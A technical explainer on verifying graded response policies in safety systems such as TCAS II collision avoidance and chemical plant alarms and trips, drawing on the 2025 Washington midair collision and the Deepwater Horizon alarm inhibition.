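# Verifying Graded Response Policies of Autonomous Systems Before Deployment

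## What a graded response policy is and what must be verified

A graded response policy is a rule that assigns a response of suitable strength to each level of estimated threat and sets when to move between responses. Collision avoidance systems in aircraft, shutdown systems in chemical plants and emergency braking in cars all follow such policies. They typically warn first, then instruct or act, and some can reverse an earlier instruction when the situation changes. Each response level is called a *rung*. The highest rungs are used only in emergencies, so engineers need evidence that they work before the system enters service. How much evidence they can get depends on which part of the system they examine.

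### An airliner and a pressure vessel

Most airliners carry TCAS II, a rule-based collision avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, describes how the system responds to a converging aircraft. TCAS II interrogates the other aircraft's transponder by radio and uses the replies to calculate the time until the two are closest. Between 20 and 48 seconds before that moment, a voice in the cockpit announces traffic. This traffic advisory (TA), the lower of the system's two alert levels, tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare for an instruction. They are not allowed to manoeuvre in response to it.

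If the threat grows, the system issues a resolution advisory (RA), typically 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. An RA gives the pilots a vertical speed to fly, such as a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, and they must comply even if a controller has told them otherwise. The system reassesses the encounter every second. If the climb is not creating enough space, the system strengthens the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute. If the other aircraft has started climbing too, the system can issue a *reversal*, an instruction to descend, with the word "now" added to mark the change. Once there is enough space, the system weakens the advisory to a level-off and then announces that the conflict is over.

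The upper levels of a graded response policy are very rarely used. In about 9 million flight hours over the core of Europe, EUROCONTROL counted 1,242 initial resolution advisories (RAs). Only five reversals and two advisories to increase a climb or descent followed. Five cases are too few to judge the reversal logic.

The second example is a pressurized chemical reactor. Suppose it normally runs at 10 bar. At 12 bar an alarm sounds, and an operator looks for the cause and perhaps increases the cooling. At 14 bar an automatic shutdown, called a trip, closes the feed valve and stops the reaction. At 16 bar the pressure forces open a spring-loaded relief valve, and the reactor vents. Engineers call the values that trigger the alarm and the trip *setpoints*; the general word is *thresholds*.

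The sequence is common, though the figures are invented. Margetts (1987) describes a batch reactor in which alarms prompt the operator at preset limits and the reaction must stop if the pressure, temperature or level passes a safe limit. The correct shutdown depends on what the plant is doing as well as on these readings. While operators are filling or emptying the reactor, a failure means abandoning the sequence and setting every valve to its safe position.

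The two systems differ in whether one fault can affect several responses, which matters for verification. TCAS II computes both kinds of advisory from the same aircraft tracks, so one bad altitude report can corrupt both the TA and the RA. In process plants, according to guidance from the British Health and Safety Executive (HSE), alarms, automatic protection and ordinary process control are distinct functions that may be independent of one another. When they are independent, a faulty alarm transmitter does not stop the trip or the relief valve from working.

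### The four parts

Every system of this kind has sensors, a threat estimate, a response rule, and a person or machine that carries out the response. The *threat estimate* is a calculation of how near or likely harm is.

| Part | Airliner | Alarm and trip | Relief valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Transponder replies, which give range and reported altitude | Pressure transmitters | The valve's own moving part |
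| Threat estimate | Time to closest approach, predicted vertical spacing | Measured pressure | None apart from the pressure itself |
| Response rule | Thresholds for the TA, the RA and later changes | Alarm above 12 bar, shutdown above 14 | Spring set to yield at 16 bar |
| Execution | Pilot, or autopilot on some aircraft | Operator for the alarm, shutdown valve for the trip | The valve itself |

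Regulators define a safety function broadly enough to include all of this. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, counts the sensor, the processing and the presentation to the crew as one alert function. For plant alarms, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* also includes the operator's response and the equipment used to carry it out. An alarm function of the simplest grade may be credited with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10, but only where the operator takes the right action.

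Even a flawless response rule does not ensure that pilots respond as it assumes. When TCAS II selects an advisory, it projects the result on the assumption that the pilot starts to respond after five seconds (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). Using radar data, EUROCONTROL found that pilots were following 55% of initial resolution advisories correctly eight seconds after the advisory. The rest included weak responses in the right direction, so not every departure was dangerous, but they also included manoeuvres in the opposite direction.

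Dividing the system also makes it possible to work with requirements that are impractical to test directly. A regulator might ask for fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, point out that proving this directly would mean running an unverified system on public roads for long enough to collect the statistics. Engineers instead derive separate requirements for the sensors, the control system and the actuators, so that meeting all of them should achieve the required accident rate. For example, the rule that a robot should stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it detects might be divided into requirements on patterns in a sensor signal, a decision and braking distance. The derivation is the weak point, because showing that these requirements together ensure the robot follows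 the original rule is harder than checking any of them alone.

### Why designers grade the response

Evidence about a threat improves as the time for acting on it runs out. Forty seconds before two aircraft would meet, a slight turn or an early level-off by either will remove the danger, and most pairs that look threatening at that point turn out to be harmless. Airline records that EUROCONTROL gathered give a sense of the proportions. A short- or medium-haul airliner receives a TA about once in 14 flights and an RA about once in 3,000, or roughly 215 TAs for every RA. (On long-haul fleets the ratio is about 95.)

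If the designers had used only one level of response, an avoidance manoeuvre, and triggered it at the current TA threshold, crews would make one every 14 flights. Each manoeuvre takes the aircraft off its assigned path, usually by no more than a few hundred feet, suspends the controller's responsibility for keeping it separated from other traffic, and can bring it into conflict with a third aircraft. A TA only prompts the crew to look out of the window. Triggering the manoeuvre at the RA threshold, with no earlier alert, would eliminate most of the unnecessary manoeuvres, but the crew would first learn of the other aircraft from an order to climb.

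Delay also has a limit beyond which no response helps. Katz and colleagues show this for a simplified version of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II that takes its responses from an optimised table. In a region just before collision, the table recommends nothing because neither climbing nor descending would help any more. Acting too early can also be a mistake. When the other aircraft is at nearly the same height and still some distance away, the table recommends waiting because it is not yet clear whether that aircraft will end up above or below.

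In the pressure vessel, disruption rises more steeply from one response to the next. An alarm takes some of an operator's attention, while a trip stops production. Some vessels have a bursting disc, a membrane that ruptures at a set pressure, in place of a relief valve. The disc acts within milliseconds, but it would be a poor first response to a sticking valve because it does not close again. HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems* warns that a large discharge may therefore continue after the pressure has fallen back.

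Grading gives engineers more to verify. They have to check each response and each transition between responses, including transitions that occur while a pilot is still carrying out the previous response. For example, TCAS II can reverse a climb or descend advisory into an instruction to maintain the present vertical speed. EUROCONTROL notes that a pilot who is changing from descent to climb at that moment may look at the display and find that the present vertical speed is already in the forbidden range. Each advisory is sensible on its own, but the transition between them causes a problem because the pilot takes a few seconds to respond.

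### Verification, validation and certification

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Engineers do this by mathematical proof where they can, and otherwise by testing the system or proving properties of a simplified model. Validation checks whether the specification is right for the world in which the system will operate. Certification is an authority's acceptance that the evidence is good enough to allow the system into use. For collision avoidance, it covers the equipment, its installation in a particular aircraft type, and how crews use it. Writers do not always keep these terms distinct. Katz and colleagues, for instance, discuss simulation, flight tests and formal proof under the heading of validation.

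A system can pass verification by meeting its specification and still fail validation because the specification doesn't suit the conditions of use. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several manufacturers built prototype collision avoidance systems that worked as specified when test aircraft flew staged encounters. But the FAA and the airlines concluded that in ordinary service the prototypes would produce so many unnecessary alarms around busy airports that crews would stop believing them.

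*Inhibition* is a condition under which designers deliberately block a rung. TCAS II, for example, issues no RAs below 1,100 feet above the ground in a climb, or below 900 feet in a descent. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the US transport safety board, describes these heights as a trade-off to limit nuisance alerts. A test in which the system gives no RA at 800 feet, with another aircraft directly ahead, confirms that it meets the specification. Checking the software cannot show whether 900 feet is the right figure, which is a question for validation.

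### Nuisance alerts, false alerts and missed threats

A policy can respond when it should not. The FAA classifies these cases by whether the equipment was working. A *nuisance alert* occurs when a system works as designed but responds unnecessarily. A *false alert* occurs when a failure, including a sensor failure, makes the system respond to a threat that does not exist. Plant engineers use the term *spurious trip* for any automatic shutdown without a hazard, whatever the cause.

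Most nuisance RAs arise when one aircraft climbs towards its assigned level while another descends towards the level 1,000 feet above. Both will level off, but TCAS II has no data on the level that either crew has set in the autopilot, so if they approach quickly, their projected paths cross. Under the international criterion, which EUROCONTROL reproduces, an RA is a nuisance unless, without the system, the aircraft would at some moment have been within both 750 feet vertically and 2 nautical miles horizontally of each other (1.2 nautical miles at lower altitudes). Analysts can apply that test only afterwards, from recorded data.

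False RAs are rarer. Two military aircraft flying close together with older transponders may reply to an interrogation at almost the same instant. The replies overlap, the receiver decodes the wrong altitude, and the computer calculates a threat where there is no aircraft. The pilot cannot tell the resulting RA from a genuine one and has to follow it.

A *missed threat* is a real threat to which the system responds too late, too weakly or not at all. Any of the four parts can be responsible: the sensors cannot detect an intruder without a working transponder, a poor estimate delays the alert, an inhibition blocks it, or the pilot does not comply. The FAA warns that frequent false or nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload, reduce its confidence in the system and may lead it to ignore a real alert. Designers who lower a threshold to catch more threats may therefore lose some of the gain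 because crews ignore alerts, and calculations about the response rule will not reveal that loss.

### The estimated state and the true state

Let *x* be the true state of the world, *z* the system's estimate of it, and *R*(*z*) the response the rule selects. Engineers can often check *R* thoroughly because its logic and inputs are well defined. Such a check establishes that *R*(*z*) is the right response to *z* for every estimate in some range, but people in the aircraft or near the vessel need it to be the right response to *x*.

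Suppose the pressure vessel's trip must act before the true pressure reaches 15 bar. With the setpoint at 14, and ignoring delays, the guarantee holds for any transmitter error smaller than 1 bar. If the transmitter reads 2 bar low, the trip acts at a true pressure of 16 bar, just as the relief valve opens. If the reading freezes at 11 bar, the trip never acts, even though the controller has met its specification on every reading it received. In general, a result about *R* also holds in the world if *z* never differs from *x* by more than some amount *e*, and if the response is adequate for every state within *e* of the estimate. The proof can cover the second condition, but the first is an empirical claim about instruments. Widening the margin to tolerate larger errors causes more spurious trips.

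In the air, an error can change the direction of the response as well as its timing. Suppose an airliner is level at 10,000 feet and an approaching aircraft is at 9,900 feet, but the other aircraft's transponder reports 10,200. Based on that report, the sensible advisory is to descend, but descending would take the airliner through the other aircraft's actual altitude. The FAA lists accurate altitude reports among the things TCAS II depends on, along with the other aircraft not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the advisory and the pilot responding as expected. Its safety studies found that TCAS II would cause some near mid-air collisions (passes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically), but that the total would be less than a tenth of the number without the system.

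Better sensors would solve only part of the problem. In the level-off encounter, the aircraft can have the same positions and speeds whether both crews are about to level off or one is about to fly through its assigned level. Even exact measurements cannot distinguish the harmless case from the dangerous one, because the difference is a crew's intention, which no instrument on the other aircraft measures.

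The relief valve largely avoids the problem because the true pressure acts on it directly, though it can still block, or open at the wrong pressure if set badly. Some installations cannot rely on a relief valve. HSE's *Safety instrumented systems for the overpressure protection of pipeline risers* covers pipework that faults could overpressurise and for which mechanical relief is absent or may be inadequate. Protection there depends on the instrumented trip, which relies on a transmitter and an estimate of the pressure.

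One way to narrow the gap is to consider several possible states instead of relying on a single estimate. ACAS X uses a weighted set of possible states and selects the response with the best average value across them, which Katz and colleagues credit with improved performance. The engineers then have to show that the weighted set fairly represents where the other aircraft might be. Leahy and colleagues consider it unclear, for autonomous systems in general, how to verify that such an internal representation matches the environment. A calibration record provides much of the evidence needed for a pressure transmitter, but no such record exists for what another pilot is about to do.

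## Specifying the steps, thresholds and exceptions

The specification for a graded response policy must state which step applies in each situation the system can meet, and what moves the system from one step to another. The full rules of TCAS II fill a long technical standard with many special conditions, but the FAA's booklet on version 7.1 describes the core rules in enough detail to work through by hand.

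### When an alert is due

TCAS II estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the range to the other aircraft by the speed at which that range is shrinking. The result is called *tau*. With the range *r* in nautical miles and the closing speed *c* in knots,

tau = 3,600 × *r* / *c*

A second calculation does the same for height, dividing the vertical separation by the vertical closing speed. An alert is due only when the aircraft pass both the horizontal and the vertical test. The thresholds depend on the airliner's own height.

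| Own height (feet) | Tau for TA / RA (seconds) | Distance modification for TA / RA (nautical miles) | Fixed vertical limit for TA / RA (feet) | Separation an RA aims for (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 / no RA | 0.30 / – | 850 / – | – |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 / 15 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 850 / 600 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 / 20 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 850 / 600 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 / 25 | 0.75 / 0.55 | 850 / 600 | 350 |
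| 10,000–20,000 | 45 / 30 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 850 / 600 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 / 35 | 1.30 / 1.10 | 850 / 700 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 / 35 | 1.30 / 1.10 | 1,200 / 800 | 700 |

The thresholds shrink towards the ground, where traffic is denser and long warning times would produce more unnecessary alerts.

Suppose an airliner is level at 15,000 feet and another aircraft at the same height is 6 nautical miles away, closing at 600 knots. Tau is 36 seconds, which is below the TA threshold of 45 but above the RA threshold of 30, so the system should issue only the TA. Six seconds later, the range is 5 nautical miles and tau is 30 seconds, so the RA is due.

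This simple division fails when aircraft close slowly. If one aircraft is overtaking another at 30 knots, tau is still 60 seconds when they are half a mile apart, and no alert is due. The RA would come at a quarter of a mile, about 1,500 feet. By then a slight turn by either pilot could bring them together much sooner than tau suggests. The designers therefore added a distance modification, *D*, which is usually written as

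modified tau = 3,600 × (*r* − *D*²/*r*) / *c*

At long range the extra term is tiny. As *r* approaches *D*, the modified tau falls to zero at any closing speed, so an alert is due by the time the range reaches *D*. In the fast encounter at 6 miles, the modified tau is 35.0 seconds for the TA and 35.4 for the RA, and the outcome is the same as before. In the slow overtake, the RA now comes at 0.93 miles instead of 0.25, and the TA at 1.20 miles instead of 0.38.

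The vertical test also has a fixed limit, shown in the table, to catch aircraft that are close in height but converging slowly. Two aircraft cruising 1,000 feet apart at 15,000 feet are outside this limit and trigger nothing. But if the lower one is climbing at 2,400 feet per minute, it would reach the other's height in 25 seconds at that rate, so the vertical test is met. This is how the level-off encounters described earlier produce nuisance RAs.

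### Choosing the manoeuvre

Once a resolution advisory is due, TCAS II chooses its direction and then its strength. It projects the other aircraft's path to closest approach and models a climb and a descent by its own aircraft. Both models assume that the pilot reacts after five seconds, then accelerates vertically at a quarter of *g* to 1,500 feet per minute. Under these assumptions, an aircraft that starts level climbs or descends about 590 feet in 30 seconds.

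If an intruder is flying level 200 feet above the airliner, a descent would give about 790 feet of separation. A climb would give about 390, and the airliner would have to pass through the intruder's height to get it, so the system chooses the downward direction. It then selects the least disruptive advisory that provides the required 400 feet. An instruction not to climb would leave only the existing 200, so the advisory is to descend. If the intruder were 500 feet above, an instruction not to climb would be enough and the pilots would stay level.

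If a manoeuvre that does not cross the other aircraft's height gives the required separation, the system selects it, even when crossing would give more. Otherwise, it falls back on crossing. Suppose the intruder is 300 feet below the airliner and climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, so that in 30 seconds it will be 450 feet above the airliner's present height. Climbing would put the airliner only about 140 feet above the intruder, while descending would put it more than 1,000 feet below, so the system advises the airliner to descend through the intruder's height. This works well only if the intruder keeps climbing. If it levels off immediately, the airliner will end up less than 300 feet below it.

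When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two systems must choose opposite directions. The first to select a direction sends a radio message that restricts the other to the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The address is unrelated to the geometry of the encounter, but comparing addresses always resolves the conflict.

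The initial resolution advisory (RA) can be weaker than the aircraft's paths seem to require. When two equipped aircraft converge vertically from well-separated heights, TCAS II version 7.0 and later first issue an RA to limit vertical speed, because both crews are probably about to level off. According to the FAA, pilots had not followed most of the initial RAs to reverse a climb or descent.

### Moving between advisories

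The rules also restrict the order in which advisories can appear. A limit on vertical speed can become a stricter limit or an order to climb, and an order to climb can become an order to climb faster. The system never starts with the fastest climb. It assumes that the pilot reacts to these later advisories within 2.5 seconds instead of five.

The system weakens a climb or descent advisory once the maneuver has produced the required separation, but it does not weaken an advisory that only limits vertical speed. Such an advisory stays in force until closest approach, unless the system has to strengthen or reverse it, or predicts with confidence that the aircraft will pass well clear of each other horizontally.

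The system may reverse its current advisory if the other aircraft's movement makes that advisory ineffective. Version 7.1 widened the conditions for reversals after a mid-air collision at Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Between two equipped aircraft, the systems may make only one reversal in response to changed geometry. This limit protects pilots from a series of contradictory orders, but it also prevents a second reversal if the other aircraft changes course again.

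### The industrial counterpart

Plant engineers often write such rules as a cause-and-effect table. Each row is a condition, each column is an action, and a cross means the condition triggers the action. The example below covers three gas detectors around a compressor. The readings are percentages of the lower flammable limit, the weakest mixture of gas and air that will burn. The figures are illustrative, though real installations use similar ones.

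| Condition | Control-room alarm | Site alarm | Stop compressor, close inlet valve | Cut power to equipment that could spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one detector above 20% | × | | | |
| Any one detector above 60% | × | × | | |
| Any two detectors above 60% | × | × | × | × |
| Any one detector faulty | × | | | |

One detector is enough to trigger the low alarm, because sending someone to look takes little effort. The shutdown requires two of the three detectors to agree, an arrangement called *voting*, so one drifting detector cannot stop the plant. The drawback is that a dense cloud around only one detector will not trigger a shutdown.

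Operators without software training can check a table like this against their knowledge of the plant, but it does not specify whether the compressor should stop when one detector is faulty and one of the other two reads 70%. No row covers two faulty detectors, although the third and fourth columns can never apply in that case. The table also does not specify whether the compressor may restart when the gas clears or must stay off until someone resets it. Crosses in a grid cannot express sequence or delay, so engineers have to supply those rules in notes or separate logic diagrams.

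### What a specification should guarantee

A sound specification covers every state, including those in which data are missing. For example, TCAS II cannot choose between a climb and a descent against an aircraft whose transponder does not report height, so it issues only a TA, and only once tau falls below the RA threshold.

Responses must not conflict, either within one system or between systems. If one aircraft approaches from above and another from below, TCAS II can combine "do not climb" with "do not descend", although the FAA notes that this compromise may not give the required separation from both. TCAS II's voice alerts stay silent while higher-priority warnings about terrain or sudden wind changes are active.

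A threat estimate that hovers around a threshold can make a system switch rapidly between rungs. The usual remedy, *hysteresis*, is to set the threshold for leaving a rung some distance from the threshold for entering it. For example, TCAS II stops issuing RAs at 900 feet above the ground in a descent but does not resume until 1,100 feet in a climb, so an aircraft levelling off at 1,000 feet does not keep gaining and losing them. TCAS II also applies a stricter test for dropping a TA than for issuing it, because crews on parallel approaches had been receiving repeated TAs about the same aircraft.

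Each step must also leave enough time for the response it requires. According to the FAA, a collision-avoidance resolution advisory (RA) issued between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground comes about 15 seconds before closest approach. After the five-second reaction and the acceleration, that gives a level aircraft time to climb only about 210 feet. If the intruder stays level at the same starting height, the resulting separation is less than the 300 feet the RA is designed to achieve, though still more than the 100-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. Allowing more time would mean alerting earlier in the busiest airspace.

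Finally, the specification must define what happens when data are missing or invalid. TCAS II monitors its own inputs, alerts the pilots when a required one fails and may disable some or all of its functions. It can also delay an RA when its record of the intruder's height is old or of poor quality. In a gas system, stopping the compressor is usually safe, so designers can count a faulty detector as a vote for shutdown. An airliner has no such safe default, since a climb ordered on bad data can cause a collision.

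### Making gaps and conflicts checkable

An engineer can find the gaps in a four-row table by reading it carefully, but TCAS II has far too many conditions for that. In the early 1990s the FAA had Nancy Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, write a formal specification of the system. The group developed a notation, the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML), so that pilots and aviation engineers, as well as computer scientists, could review the specification. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1994) describes the notation.

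RSML describes the system as a set of states with transitions between them. Each transition has a triggering event and a condition, and the condition is written as a table. This simplified example gives the condition for treating another aircraft as a threat that needs an RA:

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft reports its height | True | True |
| Horizontal tau is below the RA threshold | True | True |
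| Vertical separation is below the fixed limit | True | Either |
| Time to equal height is below the RA threshold | Either | True |

The condition holds if every entry in at least one column matches the situation. A reviewer can take one column at a time and ask whether it describes a real threat.

The notation also lets a computer look for gaps and conflicts. Suppose the transitions out of a state, for a given event, have conditions *g*₁, *g*₂, … *g*ₙ. The specification is *consistent* at that point if no two of these can be true together, because otherwise the same event could lead to two different states. It is *complete* if at least one of them is always true, because otherwise some situation has no defined response. In *Completeness and Consistency in Hierarchical State-Based Requirements* (1996), Heimdahl and Leveson automated both checks and tried them on the TCAS II requirements.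 Their method compares the conditions directly, one part of the specification at a time, and avoids the enormous task of exploring every sequence of events. (Other researchers later used model checking on parts of the specification to explore such sequences.)

The table of thresholds above contains the kind of conflict these checks are meant to find. TCAS II uses height above the ground, from a radio altimeter, for the two lowest bands and pressure altitude for the others. An aircraft 1,500 feet above an airport at an elevation of 5,400 feet has a pressure altitude of about 6,900 feet. It fits both the 1,000–2,350 row, with an RA at 15 seconds, and the 5,000–10,000 row, with an RA at 25 seconds, so the full logic needs a rule for which row applies.

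Some of the reported errors are spurious. A tool that treats "height above 5,000 feet" and "height below 1,000 feet" as unrelated statements will report a conflict in the impossible case where both are true. Engineers have to separate these from the real errors. A more basic limitation is that the checks establish only that each situation has exactly one response, not that the response is good.

### The Washington collision

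On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), reconstructs what the jet's TCAS II did.

The crew received a traffic advisory (TA) about 20 seconds before impact, as the specification requires at that height. They heard only the words "Traffic, traffic", with no direction or distance, while they were busy with a demanding approach to land. The aircraft kept converging, but no resolution advisory (RA) followed because the jet was below 900 feet. The NTSB concluded that the system had worked as designed but that its design made it ineffective.

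The limit dates from a time when aircraft waiting to take off were triggering RAs in aircraft coming in to land. Newer Mode S transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of those alerts can now be filtered out, but nobody has lowered the limit. If a specification records the reason for each inhibition, engineers can tell when that reason no longer applies.

The NTSB had MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulate the encounter with different equipment. The laboratory ran each configuration at least 100 times, varying the errors in the position data, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision.

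| Change | Reduction in near mid-air collision risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet, with RAs allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with RAs allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with the jet's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

With its present limits, which match those of TCAS II, ACAS Xa would have given the jet's crew a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still no resolution advisory. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system. At an NTSB hearing reported by FlightGlobal, the FAA's TCAS programme manager said that a prototype of ACAS Xr would have given the helicopter's crew a traffic advisory 73 seconds before the collision. The draft design stops alerting below 200 feet, so it could not help in some of the runs.

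These are large reductions, but they apply to one encounter. The simulated pilots also obeyed every RA, starting five seconds after it sounded, and EUROCONTROL's compliance figures suggest that real crews would do less well. Because every run was a version of a real collision course, the simulations could not show how many unnecessary RAs the lower limits would cause in ordinary traffic.

### What lower limits would cost

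Lowering the altitude limits would probably produce many more RAs, because pilots near busy airports often keep clear of each other by sight at distances that TCAS II treats as dangerous. The NTSB found that aeroplanes and helicopters around Washington came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month between late 2021 and the end of 2024. Receivers on the ground recorded about 15 RAs a month within 10 nautical miles of Reagan National Airport. The two counts cover different periods, and most of the close passes might not meet the criteria for an RA, but with lower limits TCAS II would check more of them against those criteria.

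An unnecessary RA is particularly disruptive close to the runway. TCAS II does not issue descend advisories below 1,100 feet, so an RA there often means abandoning the landing and rejoining the queue. People also pay less attention to alerts they hear often. The airport controllers' separate conflict alert was audible during 18 of their radio transmissions in the half hour before the collision. The NTSB cites research that found 81 to 87% of alerts from such systems were nuisance alerts.

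ACAS Xa may reduce this drawback. FAA safety studies cited by the NTSB found that it issues 65% fewer alerts overall than TCAS II while improving safety by 20%. However, those studies concern general performance, and the benefit might be smaller on final approach.

In *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, Rorie and Sadler (2026) took 12 airline and business jet pilots through 11 scenarios, some with the current limits and some with proposed limits of 500 feet on approach and 400 feet on departure. All 12 wanted the limits changed. Their main worry was that nuisance alerts would increase and erode trust in the system. The study cannot show whether that would happen, because every scenario involved a real threat and the researchers had introduced the exercise as a response to the Washington crash.

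The pilots also pointed out that an RA disappears if it is active when the aircraft descends through 900 feet, and that a crew trained not to react to TAs may take this to mean that the danger has passed. One scenario tested keeping an RA active once it had started. The cut-off is also easy to miss, because the display marks it with a small "TA ONLY" message. When the NTSB asked five PSA pilots at what height RAs stop, only one answered correctly.

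The proposed limit of 500 feet might not have been low enough in Washington. According to NTSB data, the jet was about 760 feet above the ground 48 seconds before impact, and the aircraft collided at about 300 feet. On a steady descent, the jet would have been at roughly 440 feet with 15 seconds left, when TCAS II issues RAs in its lowest active band. ACAS Xa might have alerted before the jet descended below 500 feet, but the reductions in the table are for a limit of 300 feet.

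Another inhibition would remain even at 300 feet. Older Mode C transponders report height but not whether the aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS II estimates the ground level, treats any such aircraft less than 360 feet above it as being on the ground, and issues no advisories against that aircraft. This rule did not apply to the Army helicopter, which was at about 260 feet 48 seconds before the collision, because its crew had switched to Mode S about eight minutes before impact. If the helicopter had still been replying only in Mode C, the jet's crew would probably not have received even the TA.

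The case for lowering the limits is therefore strong for aircraft with Mode S transponders, but choosing the right height requires a count of nuisance alerts that nobody has published. The NTSB recommended that the FAA evaluate lower limits for ACAS Xa and, if they prove safe, require airlines to fit systems that use them. No airliner yet carries ACAS Xa. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) quotes a manufacturer's product manager who does not expect it in service before 2035 to 2040 unless Congress speeds up its introduction.

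### The alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* and exploded, killing 11 people. Investigators from the US Coast Guard and the federal offshore regulator heard that the general alarm, the signal for everyone on board to go to their emergency stations, had been inhibited so that it would not sound automatically. The gas detectors still reported to a panel on the bridge, where someone had to decide whether to sound the alarm. The rig's chief electronics technician testified that managers did not want false alarms waking people at night. Transocean, the rig's owner, defended the setting as accepted maritime practice that left the decision to the crew on a bridge that was always staffed.

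Gas alarms from many parts of the rig appeared on the panel within minutes. The bridge crew sounded the general alarm only after the explosions had begun. The Coast Guard also found that gas detection did not automatically shut down the engines, a likely source of ignition, and that the crew did not shut them down by hand in time.

As in Washington, people had blocked a response because it had activated falsely or unnecessarily, and the lower-level response worked but the higher-level one did not follow. The jet's pilots could not restore the RA, but the rig's crew could have sounded the alarm at any time. With the automatic alarm inhibited, sounding it depended on a few people interpreting many signals under extreme stress. An alternative was voting, which would have required two detectors to agree before the general alarm sounded automatically. One faulty detector could not then have woken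 the crew, but gas spreading across the rig would still have set off the alarm.

Engineers also have to verify the settings in use as well as the written design. The rig's crew could switch the general alarm between automatic and manual operation, so a test in automatic mode would have shown it working correctly. TCAS II carries a similar but smaller risk because pilots can select a TA-only mode that blocks RAs at every height.

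## Turning noisy sensor readings into a threat judgement

The thresholds in a specification are exact numbers, but the system compares them with estimates made from imperfect readings. Engineers use four techniques to make those estimates good enough to act on. A tracking filter smooths successive readings, a safety margin allows for the remaining error, voting keeps one failed sensor from deciding the outcome, and a confirmation delay screens out brief disturbances. Each works best when errors are independent. Serious failures tend to occur when errors are correlated, and a test that generates only independent errors will not find them.

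### Tracking

TCAS II infers closing speed from changes in range, which it measures by timing replies to its radio interrogations. According to Katz and colleagues, it interrogates other aircraft once every five seconds or once every second, depending on how threatening they are.

Suppose each range reading has a typical error of 30 feet. Subtracting two readings taken a second apart gives a closing speed with a typical error of 30 × √2, or 42 feet per second, which is about 25 knots. Fitting a straight line through ten such readings cuts the error to about 2 knots, because the aircraft moves much further in that time while the errors stay the same size. But the slope of the line is the average speed over nine seconds. If the speed is changing steadily, this equals the speed the aircraft had four and a half seconds ago.

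A tracking filter does something similar without storing the old readings. Suppose its current estimates are a range of 10,000 feet and a closing speed of 200 feet per second. It predicts a range of 9,800 feet one second later, but the new reading is 9,760. The filter moves its range estimate part of the way towards the reading, say half, to 9,780. The 40-foot difference also suggests that the aircraft is closing faster than estimated, so the filter adds a smaller fraction of the difference, say 15%, to the speed, which becomes 206 feet per second. A *Kalman filter*, the usual choice in collision avoidance, recalculates those two fractions at every step from the uncertainty of the current estimate and the expected error of the next reading.

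Small fractions suppress noise but make the filter slow to respond to a manoeuvre. For example, suppose an aircraft starts level and reaches a climb of 1,500 feet per minute after three seconds. With the same two fractions, and even with perfect height readings, the filter estimates a climb of only about 390 feet per minute at that moment and about 1,150 three seconds later. Larger fractions would detect the climb sooner, but they would also turn more of the ordinary noise into false climbs and descents.

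Older transponders report height in steps of 100 feet, so an aircraft climbing steadily at 500 feet per minute changes its report once every 12 seconds. A tracker that treated each report as exact would calculate no climb for 11 seconds and then a climb of 6,000 feet per minute for one second. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes a change to the ACAS X height tracker that accounts for these steps, and reports that it greatly improves performance against aircraft with these transponders.

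An error of a given number of knots in closing speed matters most when two aircraft are closing slowly, because it is then a larger percentage of the speed. It throws off tau, the estimated time to closest approach, by roughly the same percentage. The table shows how an error of 20 knots in either direction affects an alert that should come at a tau of 30 seconds.

| | Closing at 600 knots | Closing at 60 knots |
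|---|---|---|
| Error as a share of the speed | 3% | 33% |
| Range at which the alert comes (nautical miles) | 4.83 to 5.17 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Spread in the time of the alert | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |

The distance modification in TCAS II reduces this problem as well as the one it was designed for. With *D* set at 0.80 nautical miles, the RA in the slow encounter comes at a range between 0.98 and 1.20 nautical miles. The spread in alert times falls from 20 seconds to about 13, and the latest alert comes well before the earliest one that simple tau would give.

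Averaging sensor readings cannot remove an error that persists from one reading to the next. TCAS II estimates the direction of another aircraft from small differences in the signal at its antenna. Katz and colleagues note that the resulting errors are correlated in time, so if one reading is too far to the left, the next probably will be too. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the specification tolerates bearing errors of up to 27 degrees. At a range of three nautical miles, an error that large puts the other aircraft about 1.4 nautical miles from its true position. The designers therefore based resolution advisories (RAs) on range, closing speed and height. A poor bearing still makes the pilot look in the wrong part of the sky and makes it harder for the system to recognise that an aircraft will pass safely to one side.

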